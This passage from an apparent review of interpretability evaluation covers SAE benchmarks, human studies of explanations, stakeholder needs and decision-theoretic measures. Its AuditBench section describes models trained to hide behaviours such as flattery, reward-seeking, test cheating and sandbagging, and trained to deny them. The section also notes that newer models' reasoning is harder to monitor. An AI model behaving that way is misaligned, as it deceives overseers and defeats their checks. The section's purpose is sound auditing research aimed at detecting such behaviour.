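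The most reliable measure in SAEBench tests how well a few features can identify a concept, such as the language of a text, using 113 datasets. An older version uses five and is noisier. Adding datasets is a practical way to improve the other measures too, but it would not make them evidence about people. Even SAEBench's most practical tasks are functionally grounded, because they involve no human participants.

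### People and feature labels

Few experiments have people judge or use feature labels, and those that do are small. Most check whether a language model can acceptably replace human judges. For *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the labelling and scoring procedure on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched GPT-5 mini's 97.3% of the time, but if the feature was inactive in most passages, a person and the model could agree that often mainly by both answering "no". The correlation of 0.74 between the human and automated scores is more informative. At that level, nearly half of the variation in one set of scores is unexplained by the other.

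*From Input to Output* (2026) studies interpretations that cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. Two researchers who had worked with SAEs rated the plausibility of 40 interpretations without seeing the automated scores. Their pass-or-fail judgments matched the automated scores in 38 cases for one researcher and 37 for the other. The agreement is more convincing because the sample deliberately included low, middle and high scores, but experts can still find a false interpretation plausible.

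Kerrigan and colleagues came closest to testing how people use features. Five PhD students who knew about SAEs spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier with a visual tool, then gave feedback in interviews. They liked being able to rank features by how often the classifier made mistakes when each was active. But some features had no clear meaning, and a passage that had activated a feature didn't always activate it again when copied into the tool, because the surrounding text had also mattered. The study had no score and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the features helped the students understand the classifier.

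A more useful test would measure simulation gain, which is how much feature labels help people predict a model's answers to new prompts. Researchers could compare the predictions of people given real labels, placebo labels or no labels. Labels from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on networks with random weights would make good placebos, because they look sensible and score well on automated tests.

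### Audits for hidden behaviour

In an auditing exercise, one group trains a model to have a hidden tendency, and another group tries to find it. Such exercises are the closest equivalent to testing explanations on fraud analysts at work.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two auditing exercises from 2025. In the first, run by Marks's team, four teams investigated a model that secretly pursued high scores from the system used to train it, and three of them discovered this. Four results are too few to show which tools made the difference, and the exercise can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer. In the second, run by Taylor's team, auditors with access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify which models deliberately underperformed on tests.

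Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or cheating on programming tests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess.

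The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if a language model judged any of them correct. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

Some tools needed only the model's inputs and outputs. With *prefilling*, the agent wrote the first words of the model's reply. With *user sampling*, the model wrote the user's next message. With *text completion*, the model continued text outside the chat format. In the assisted versions of these tools, another language model wrote varied prompts for the agent. Other tools, including SAEs, used the model's internal activity.

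| Extra tool | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On average, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but they lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained with the more robust method not to confess.

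SAEs did help in individual cases. One model criticised AI regulation whenever someone asked about specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, because it could use features about regulation and criticism of government to choose what to ask. But assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each succeeded in 15 attempts.

The table overstates the disadvantage of internal tools, because only the input–output tools had assisted versions. Without that assistance, the input–output tools did no better than chat. The SAE tool examined activity from 50 generic prompts, so a version that generated prompts to suit the investigation might do better. Text completion also had an advantage on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, since it could get them to reproduce similar text. When a tendency arises by accident in ordinary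 training, there may be no such documents to reproduce.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could reveal good evidence without helping the agent. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A test of whether the SAE's output contained relevant evidence would have counted this as a success. SimEvals, which also measure the information in an explanation, have the same limitation.

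AuditBench counts as application-grounded for a laboratory that plans to use AI agents as auditors, because an agent is then the intended user of the tools. Even so, its agent is Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might get more from the same evidence. If people will do the auditing, the agent is only a stand-in, and the benchmark can't show which tools people would use well.

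### Usefulness and understanding

Results like these have divided researchers over whether to judge interpretability by its usefulness. In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin said Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead" because he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and toward specific safety problems. The team now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot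 To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested as an influence on this approach.

By this standard, AuditBench is a good kind of evaluation, because it has a concrete goal and compares SAEs with simply talking to the model. But it is a proxy task, so it still needs validation. Its results changed greatly with how the hidden behaviour was trained, and nobody knows which version most resembles a real case.

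Critics object that usefulness on today's tasks is the wrong target. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability adds overhead and then has to compete with methods that don't, so research survives by improving scores rather than by producing understanding. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

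The historical argument supports funding some research without an obvious use, but it gives little reason to exempt that research from testing. Astronomers could check the predictions Newton's theory made about the planets long before anyone had a practical use for the theory. Researchers who claim to understand a language model can test their claim in the same way, by predicting how the model will respond to unfamiliar prompts or to changes in its internal activity. The two sides also disagree less than the argument suggests, since Nanda and colleagues still accept curiosity-driven research if it has a time limit and ends with a test on a proxy task.

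Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the company's interpretability team had aimed to understand neural networks fully but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Examples include detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

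One of Lindsey's reasons affects how to read the comparisons with simpler methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, methods that rely on what a model writes will become less effective. Tools that performed worse than those methods on Llama 3.3 could then outperform them on newer models, so auditors would need to repeat the comparisons for each generation.

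Some recent work tests understanding directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. They judge it by whether it reveals the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Nile meets the sea might represent "Egypt" before it answers "Cairo". The lens did better than two earlier versions, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the result as preliminary. This kind of test needs no immediate application, but it assumes that the model reasons through the expected step. A model that had memorised the answer might never represent "Egypt".

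## How stakeholders differ in competence and goals

A *stakeholder* is any person or group that uses, builds or oversees an AI system or is affected by its decisions. Auditors who search language models for hidden tendencies usually know a lot about machine learning. A loan officer or a nurse may know very little about it, and wants an explanation for other reasons. Researchers have sorted stakeholders by role, knowledge and situation, and their choice affects whom they recruit for an experiment and what they count as success.

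### Six roles

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) proposed six roles. The table shows these roles for a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants.

| Role | At the bank | What they want from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Creators build or own the system | Data scientists or an outside supplier | Ways to improve the system |
| Operators enter data and receive the output | Staff who deal with customers | To ask the right question and pass on a useful answer |
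| Executors make decisions with the output | Senior lending staff | Good decisions |
| Decision-subjects feel the effects | The applicant | To understand, challenge or change the decision |
| Data-subjects supplied the training data | Past applicants | To know how their data affects other people |
| Examiners audit or investigate | Financial regulators | To check how the system behaves |

An "operator" in this scheme works the AI system, and in a factory that may not be the person who runs the plant.

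These goals can conflict. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may worry that applicants who understand the system too well will game it. If an experiment showed that an explanation helped applicants predict their own scores, applicants would welcome that result, but the lender might not.

One person can also hold several roles. A driver using a phone for directions enters the request, chooses the road and is affected by the result, so she is operator, executor and decision-subject. In the medical case, Tomsett and colleagues debated who the executor was, because the doctor recommends a treatment but the patient decides whether to have it. For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and 16 had worked in more than one role.

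Other schemes have fewer roles. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) divides people into model builders, breakers and consumers. A doctor and a patient are both consumers of a diagnostic model, but they would need very different explanations because only the doctor has medical training.

### Knowledge and goals as separate questions

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that describing stakeholders by role mixes up what they know with what they need. They describe knowledge with a grid of three types and three areas. Formal knowledge comes from long study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider surroundings, which they call the *milieu*.

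| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine learning** | The mathematics of training a model | Using machine-learning software | Tricks of the trade |
| **Lending** | Theories of credit risk | Working with credit files | Memories of similar applicants |
| **Milieu** | The history of discriminatory lending | Everyday use of AI products | Having been refused a loan |

They describe needs separately, at three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it. The second has seven objectives, such as improving the model, justifying a decision to someone else or contesting one. The third has five tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives. For example, a loan applicant looks for signs of discrimination to contest a refusal, while a loan officer looks for them to decide how much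 weight to give the score.

Listing stakeholders' competence separately from their goals makes it easier to notice people whom a classification by role overlooks. A patient who knows her own symptoms may spot an error that no developer would, though most researchers treat debugging as a job for developers. Separate lists also help researchers choose substitutes when participants are hard to recruit. Medical students may be acceptable substitutes for doctors because they share doctors' formal knowledge of medicine. People who have never dealt with a lender are poor substitutes for loan applicants, even though neither group has technical training.

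Suresh and colleagues tested their scheme by coding 58 papers, with at least two people coding each. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 papers and formal knowledge of the milieu in four. Justifying decisions and improving models appeared in 21 papers each, contesting a decision in seven, and understanding how one's own data is used in six. The coding shows that the scheme can describe the literature and that researchers have neglected the people affected by AI systems. Only an experiment could show whether people in different cells of the grid benefit from different explanations.

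### Situations of use

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked which qualities of an explanation matter in six situations: improving a model, assessing what it can do, making a decision with it, adjusting its settings, learning about a subject from it, and auditing it. The same person can move between these situations. A loan officer might make decisions in the morning and audit a sample of old cases in the afternoon, and need different qualities in an explanation for each task.

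In a survey, 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience rated the importance of 12 qualities of explanations from 1 to 5. Each specialist considered one of five applications, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. The online workers all considered an investment tool and skipped the questions about improving a model. The table gives the two groups' combined averages for four of the qualities in three of the situations.

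| Quality | Assessing the AI | Making a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Showing the AI's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

The importance of completeness varied most. An auditor has to know everything a model relies on, whereas someone deciding a single case can do without most of that information. Among the specialists, the qualities that mattered differed significantly by situation but not by application. Findings about decision support in hiring might therefore carry over better to decision support in medicine than to auditing in hiring. However, the survey had only about seven specialists per application, so it could have missed a sizeable difference between applications.

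The specialists and the investors largely agreed. They differed most clearly on personalisation (fitting explanations to the reader's needs and preferences), which the investors rated at 3.88 and the specialists at 3.14. Both groups also gave high ratings to explanations that include a statement of their limitations (4.27 overall), which few methods provide.

These ratings are opinions about imagined situations, since nobody in the survey used an explanation to do anything. In the experiments on photographs of meals, people preferred the explanation that made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights to combine a method's scores into one total for each situation. Most of the weights lie between 3 and 4.7, so the total would be little better than a simple average. The ratings are more useful for choosing which qualities to test first.

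### Measuring competence before the test

Stakeholders' competence has at least three relevant parts. *Domain knowledge* is knowledge of the work itself, such as lending. *Machine-learning knowledge* covers how models learn and fail, and what their explanations mean. *Statistical literacy* is the ability to reason about chances, averages and graphs. People can have any one of these without the others. For example, an experienced doctor may misread a probability, and a good programmer may not know which symptoms are dangerous.

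Short tests can measure each part before participants see any explanations. A bank might use questions like these:

| Part | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Judge 20 past applications without AI | Whether each loan was repaid |
| Machine-learning knowledge | Income contributes −5 to an applicant's score in a linear model. Would earning more lower the score? | No. It would raise the score |
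| Statistical literacy | One loan in ten goes bad. An AI flags 90% of bad loans and 10% of good ones. What share of flagged loans is bad? | Half. Of 100 loans, it flags 9 of the 10 bad ones and 9 of the 90 good ones |

*Explaining with Examples* (2021) compared ways of explaining unfamiliar charts and tested how well participants read graphs. The test scores strongly predicted how well people understood the charts (p < 0.001). The researchers could also use the scores to check that no type of explanation had been assigned better graph readers by chance.

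Job titles are a poor substitute for such tests. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors did slightly worse overall at making tutoring decisions than people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants (p = 0.021). When both groups saw only the AI's answer, the tutors scored 70.3% and the Prolific participants 74.2%. A researcher who relied on job titles to identify the more competent group would have picked the wrong one, at least for this task.

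Experts also differ in how they judge explanations. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, asked seven experts to rate explanations of automatic control systems, including one for a chemical process. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy, so an average rating may not represent any of the experts' views. Naagarajan and colleagues say that theorists valued mathematical rigour while practitioners wanted something they could act on. Differences in expertise may also have contributed. The group consisted of four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists, and a psychologist isn't well placed to judge whether an account of a chemical reactor is correct.

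Self-ratings are easier to collect than test scores but harder to interpret. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 222 physicians in which those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly made more correct diagnoses. Radiologists also rated themselves higher than other doctors did, so their confidence in radiology may have influenced their answers.

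Researchers should test participants' knowledge before the experiment, because explanations can teach. If they measured machine-learning knowledge afterward, people who had spent an hour with good explanations would score higher, and explanations would seem to work best for people who already knew more. Researchers should also use the full scores rather than splitting people into "novices" and "experts" at the median, which can put two people with nearly the same score in different groups.

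### Time

The time people have available depends on their work, and even highly competent people may have very little. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals and found large differences within the industry. Investigators of financial crime had to clear cases in one to three days, and customer-service staff had a strict time limit for each conversation, but one developer was content to start a calculation in the evening and read the result the next morning.

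Most of these comments concern how long a system takes to respond. A faster computer won't shorten the time a person needs to read the response. The fraud analysts at the online retailer, for example, received their explanations promptly but still took longer to decide.

Researchers can easily mistake the effect of time for the effect of competence. If engineers read explanations with no time limit while operators get 30 seconds, the engineers may do better because they had time to finish reading. To avoid this, researchers can give both groups the same limits, or give some people in each group a short limit and others a long one. The second design also shows whether an explanation that fails in 30 seconds would work in five minutes.

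### Whether competence changes the effect

Experts usually outperform novices with or without an explanation, so their higher scores are no evidence that the explanation suits them. What matters for choosing explanations is the *interaction*, the difference between the gains of the two groups:

interaction = (novices with − novices without) − (experts with − experts without)

Suppose an explanation raises novices' accuracy from 60% to 72% and experts' from 90% to 94%. Novices gain 12 percentage points and experts gain 4, an interaction of 8 points in the novices' favor. But the explanation removes 30% of the novices' errors (12 of 40) and 40% of the experts' (4 of 10), so experts gain more on that scale. Researchers should choose the scale in advance, using percentage points if each correct decision has a fixed value and the percentage of errors removed if that proportion matters more.

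Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Suppose *N* people are split into four equal groups and their scores have a variance of σ². The estimate of the explanation's average effect compares two halves of the sample and has a variance of 4σ²/*N*. The estimate of the interaction combines four averages of *N*/4 people each and has a variance of 16σ²/*N*, so its margin of error is twice as wide. The insulin study mentioned earlier had four junior and four senior clinicians, far too few to detect an interaction.

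Many researchers instead test each group separately, which can mislead. In the X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians correct advice about each patient, with or without marks on the image showing where to look. The marks raised the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.66 points (p = 0.042) and that of radiologists by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). The paper's title and abstract emphasise the benefit to non-experts, but a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't show that the gains differ significantly. They differ by 2.25 points, and a rough calculation from the two p-values gives that difference a margin of error of about seven points either way. The statistical model had no term for an interaction between the marks and the physician group.

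The advice was always correct, so the experiment can't show whether doctors with less training in reading X-rays are more easily misled by a confident mark in the wrong place.

*AI Knows Best?* tested whether AI assistance in general, rather than explanations alone, helped tutors and online participants differently. The assistance helped overall (p = 0.009), and its benefit did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.341).

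### Telecom engineers and desk agents

*Evaluating Explainability Methods Intended for Multiple Stakeholders* (Martin, Liret and colleagues, 2021) compared two groups in a telecommunications company. Field engineers install and repair equipment and write notes about each job. Desk agents, who lack the engineers' training, read the notes and decide the next step, such as sending a hoist or arranging traffic control. An AI system recommended one of 29 next steps by finding similar past notes. It explained the recommendation by highlighting shared words and quoting sentences that summed up how the notes were alike or different.

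Engineers judged the explanation useful in 15 of 23 interactions (65%), and desk agents reported that it supported their work in 20 of 30 (67%). These figures measure different things. The engineers rated explanations in a trial of the software, with time to comment in detail, while the agents used the software in their daily work. Neither group had a comparison without explanations, and the agents' figure is self-reported, so it doesn't establish that their decisions improved.

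The comments are more informative than the percentages. Engineers mostly discussed the highlighted words and asked whether the explanation followed their own reasoning. Desk agents tended to prefer the summary sentences and cared whether the explanation helped them finish the job. Some agents also suspected that the system was monitoring them, which would lower their ratings of any explanation. During the design work, participants pointed out that an experienced desk agent may know more than an apprentice engineer, which is another reason to measure competence directly.

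Martin and colleagues also proposed two measures that need no human ratings. The system represents each note and each explanation as a point in space, with similar texts close together. If *x* is the new note, *c* the average position of the similar past notes and *e* the explanation, then

Meet-In-The-Middle = distance between (x + c)/2 and e

Trust-Your-Neighbours = distance between c and e

Suppose *x* is at (0, 0), *c* at (4, 2) and *e* at (2, 3). The midpoint of *x* and *c* is (2, 1), so the first measure is 2. The second is √5, or about 2.2. The idea is that a reader needs help with the region between the new note and the old ones, so a good explanation should lie close to that region.

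The engineers' ratings suggested nearly the opposite. Explanations very close to the target point tended not to be useful, and most of the useful ones lay at least a certain distance away, possibly because a sentence almost identical to the notes gives the reader no new information. This pattern comes from graphs of 23 interactions, without a statistical test, and the researchers never compared the measures with the desk agents' answers. A more basic limitation is that neither formula includes anything about the reader. An explanation gets the same score whether an engineer or a desk agent reads it, so the measures can't show which of them it suits.

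### What professionals ask for

Some professionals don't want explanations at all. Hoffman and colleagues report that only about half of their 18 interviewees always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The detailed counts are hard to match to that figure. Three people said they wanted to know how the AI worked, four said that they or others didn't need the technical details, and five complained that explanations were always too shallow or too detailed. The interviewers worked from seven planned questions, but people answered in their own words, so each count includes only those who made the point explicitly.

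Interviewees in different roles also had some of the same needs. Eleven wanted to know about the data or see how the system responded to more examples, which a list of feature weights for one decision doesn't provide. Many preferred to experiment with the system or talk to its developers. Thirteen spoke about what other people needed to understand, and some had to explain the system to someone else, such as a commander. A test of how well a person understands an explanation wouldn't measure whether they can explain it to others. All 18 had postgraduate degrees and were well into their careers, so their willingness to work things out for themselves may not be typical.

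In the finance interviews, one data scientist described showing a business team SHAP plots for a credit-scoring model. The team were used to regression coefficients and didn't understand the plots, so he turned them by hand into descriptions of whether each feature had a linear, inverse or complex relationship with the score. Evite and colleagues call this a "translation layer". Another interviewee used language models to put SHAP values into plain words, and a third stressed that such output needs constant manual checking.

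A translation is a new explanation and needs its own tests, even when the original SHAP values have high fidelity. For example, if the translated version says only that missed payments have an "inverse" relationship with the score, a manager might conclude that the tenth missed payment matters as much as the first, which may be false. The interviews included no test of whether the business team understood the model better afterwards, so the case is good evidence of the problem but only weak evidence that translation solves it.

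### When preference and performance diverge

Designers often assume that beginners want simple explanations and experts want technical detail. Some evidence supports this. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices tended to rate explanations higher than experts did (p = 0.082), and experts complained more about missing detail. A senior nurse quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that junior staff who are still learning need explanations more than senior staff do.

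Other results don't fit the assumption. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) surveyed 58 people and found no relationship between how well they knew an app and how much detail they wanted. A sample of that size can miss correlations weaker than about 0.26, so a modest link remains possible. In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024), people with high expertise understood plain text better than a graph and found text more usable than a display based on SHAP. Evidently, technical displays don't suit experts just because experts can read them. Non-experts showed no difference between text and graph, though an earlier study cited in the paper had found that laypeople did better with text.

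These preferences don't show who makes better decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an investment experiment in which people with less expertise moved further toward the AI's advice on every behavioural measure. The more expert participants moved less but expressed more moral trust in the AI. Relying on a trust questionnaire would therefore have wrongly identified the more expert group as the one at risk of following bad advice. The experiment also varied how the AI personalised its advice. The effect of personalisation did not reliably differ with expertise, although only 88 participants counted as highly expert.

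The X-ray experiment showed a similar mismatch. When the same advice was labeled as coming from an AI instead of a radiologist, radiologists' confidence in their diagnoses rose by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, while other doctors' confidence hardly rose. Accuracy rose by about 3 points for radiologists and 4 for the other doctors, but neither increase was statistically significant.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding by Paleja's team that explanations can lower experts' performance. This may be because experienced people already have an efficient picture of how the system behaves, and the explanation disrupts it. The 2026 study adds little support for this finding, since its own differences between conditions were not significant.

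An average improvement can hide people who got worse. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's prediction, then diagnosed the same images with explanations as well. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of the 20 would have got worse by chance rather than because of the explanations, since each person judged only 16 images and changing one answer is enough to move a score by several points. To find out whether explanations make a particular kind of dermatologist less accurate, researchers would need more images per person and a measure of competence from before the experiment.

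### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, entitles some of these people to information. Its main duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

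Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on most kinds of high-risk AI system has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU's data protection law also lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Deployers should check the current version of the Act before relying on the original dates.

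The Act sets no measurable test for explanations. Providers have to state a system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, but no article defines a score for "clear and meaningful" or specifies how many overseers must interpret an output correctly. A bank could still base a test on the Act's wording. It could show its staff a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and count how often they interpret the outputs correctly and override the wrong ones, though it would have to choose the pass mark itself.

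Three documents from standards bodies also set no minimum score for explanations. The US standards agency NIST published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Under these principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, the reasons should be meaningful to their audience, they should accurately reflect how the system works, and the system should recognise the limits of its knowledge. The second principle corresponds to human-grounded tests and the third to fidelity measures. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 asks organisations to explain and document their models and to interpret outputs in context. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes approaches to explainability for different stakeholders.

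In practice, much depends on what a regulator will accept. A consultant who certifies AI systems told Evite and colleagues that a financial system without explainability would not get approval, and another interviewee said that explanations were mostly for the regulator. A bank that designs its explanations for the regulator may win approval without finding out whether applicants can use them.

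## Deriving a measure from a stakeholder's decision

If a stakeholder has a decision to make, an evaluator can score an explanation by how much it improves that decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) expresses this idea in formulas using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. A revision under the same title (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) applies the formulas to earlier experiments. The online retailer's Percent Dollar Regret, which put a price on each kind of mistake, is a measure of this type.

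### The parts of a decision

The framework describes a decision by four things:

- **Actions:** what the person can do.
- **States:** the possible facts that determine which action is best. The person doesn't know which one is true.
- **Utilities:** a number u(a, s) for how good action *a* is in state *s*.
- **Prior probabilities:** how likely each state is before the person learns anything about the case.

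The person then sees information that may include the details of the case (X), the model's prediction (Ŷ) and an explanation (Z). The evaluator needs data on how often each piece of information occurs with each state.

The paper's main example is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy, an invasive test for a disease. In the revised version, a biopsy has a value of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing a biopsy has a fixed value *e*. If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy has an average value of *p*, so the doctor should do one whenever *p* is above *e*.

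A doctor may be unable to name a value for *e*, but she can probably say how many unnecessary biopsies she would accept to find one case of the disease. If she would accept *n*, then *e* = 1/(*n* + 1), so accepting four gives 0.2 and accepting one gives 0.5. Her answer also reflects the harm of missing a disease, because a doctor who fears it more will accept more unnecessary biopsies. The 2025 version used payoffs of 0 for a biopsy that finds disease, −100 for an unnecessary one and −10 for no biopsy, which gives *e* = 0.9, or nine cases found for every unnecessary biopsy.

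### What the information is worth

Without information about individual patients, the best the doctor can do is treat them all alike. With information, she can choose the best action for each. If E stands for an average, the two scores are

R(nothing) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

R(X) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | X] ]

and the value of the information is R(X) − R(nothing). Hullman and colleagues call this difference the theoretic value of explanation.

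Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. The information raises the probability of disease to 0.8 for a quarter of patients and lowers it to 0.133 for the rest. Without the information, a doctor with *e* = 0.5 should biopsy nobody, which gives her an expected utility of 0.5. With it, she should biopsy the high-risk quarter, which gives her 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575, so the information is worth 0.075 to her.

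| Value of *e* | Best policy without information | Best policy with information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Biopsy everyone: 0.30 | Biopsy the high-risk quarter: 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | Biopsy nobody: 0.50 | Biopsy the high-risk quarter: 0.575 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | Biopsy nobody: 0.90 | Biopsy nobody: 0.90 | 0 |

The same information helps a doctor with *e* = 0.2 avoid unnecessary biopsies and a doctor with *e* = 0.5 find disease. It is worthless to a doctor with *e* = 0.9, because even a probability of 0.8 isn't high enough to justify a biopsy. It would be worth most (0.125) to a doctor with *e* = 0.3, who has no reason to prefer either action without it. A fidelity score would be the same for all of these doctors.

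An evaluator can calculate this value before recruiting anyone. If it is close to zero, a disappointing result would reveal little about the explanation, because the task left almost no room for improvement. Hullman stresses in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this ceiling depends on the task, not the explanation method. It can therefore help a team choose a task, but not decide between LIME and SHAP.

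### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Hullman and colleagues prove that someone who already has the input and the prediction, and who reasons perfectly, gains nothing from an explanation computed from them:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information can't make it more useful to an ideal decision-maker. For example, someone who knows the refused applicant's income, her four missed payments and the bank's formula can work out the attributions of −5 and −15. Hearing them doesn't change the probability that the applicant would repay a loan, so it doesn't change the best decision either. By the same reasoning, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who has the full input.

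The theorem has conditions that many real cases don't meet. The reasoner has to see everything the model saw. If the model used a blood test that the doctor hasn't seen, an explanation that mentions the result gives her new information. The explanation also has to come from the input and the prediction alone. A statement that the model has been right in 60% of similar cases draws on other data and could help even an ideal reasoner. A readout of a language model's internal activity could also help an ideal reasoner if several models all give the same answer and she doesn't know which one she is auditing.

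People can gain from an explanation even when the conditions hold, because they don't use information perfectly. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A person may take in the details imprecisely, as a busy analyst might with the 112 features of an order, and a short list of the important ones could help her understand the order better. Or she may judge the probabilities well but choose badly, perhaps for lack of time. Comparing the explanation with her own reasoning could then help her decide whether to follow the model.

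Both routes require some prior knowledge. Someone who doesn't know which symptoms go with a disease can't tell a good reason from a bad one, and would be helped more by being told how likely the prediction is to be right.

### What people have not already used

Experienced people already use much of the available information. To allow for this, the evaluator collects people's own decisions, H, on a set of cases and calculates

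complementary value = R(H, X) − R(H)

R(H) is the best score that an ideal reasoner could get from seeing only those decisions. Suppose a doctor with *e* = 0.5 recognises half of the high-risk patients and biopsies only them. These biopsied patients make up 12.5% of all patients, so R(H) = 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.875 × 0.5 = 0.5375. Full information would give 0.575, so the complementary value is 0.0375. For a colleague who already recognises every high-risk patient, the complementary value is zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about AI advice in general, which can be valuable to non-experts and add almost nothing for an expert.

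In the 2025 paper's example with real data, the task was to estimate house prices. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points, but by only 9 points if the reasoner already had people's own estimates.

The last measure needs an experiment:

behavioral value = average score with the explanation − average score without it

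Both groups see the input and the prediction, but only one sees the explanation. If the doctor's average score rises from 0.5375 to 0.55 with the explanation, the behavioral value is 0.0125, a third of the gain available to her.

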